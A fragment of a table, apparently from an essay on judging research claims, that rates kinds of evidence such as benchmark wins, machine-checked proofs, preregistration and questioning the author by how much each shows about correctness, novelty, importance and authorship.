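| Beating published results | Strong, with fresh data and a well-tuned baseline | Weak, since tuning or a known method can also win | Depends on the task and the size of the gain | None |
| Machine-checked proof | Nearly conclusive for the formal statement | None by itself; strong if the problem was famous and open | Depends on the problem | None |
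| Laboratory confirmation | Strong for the effect measured | None without a literature search | Depends on the effect | None |
| Later use by others | Strong if the use would fail were the result false | Some, as specialists may recognize earlier work | Strong if present; weak evidence against little-read work if absent | None |
| Provenance record | Helps others find errors | May reveal the source of an idea | None | Strong for who made each choice; weak for understanding |
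| Preregistration | Guards against explanations invented afterwards | None | None | Moderate, if it is clear who made the prediction |
| Reporting every run | Corrects for selection | None | None | Can show whether people chose well |
| Questioning the author | May expose errors | May reveal the source of an idea | Some, if the author can explain why the result matters | Strong for present understanding; weak for who had the idea first |
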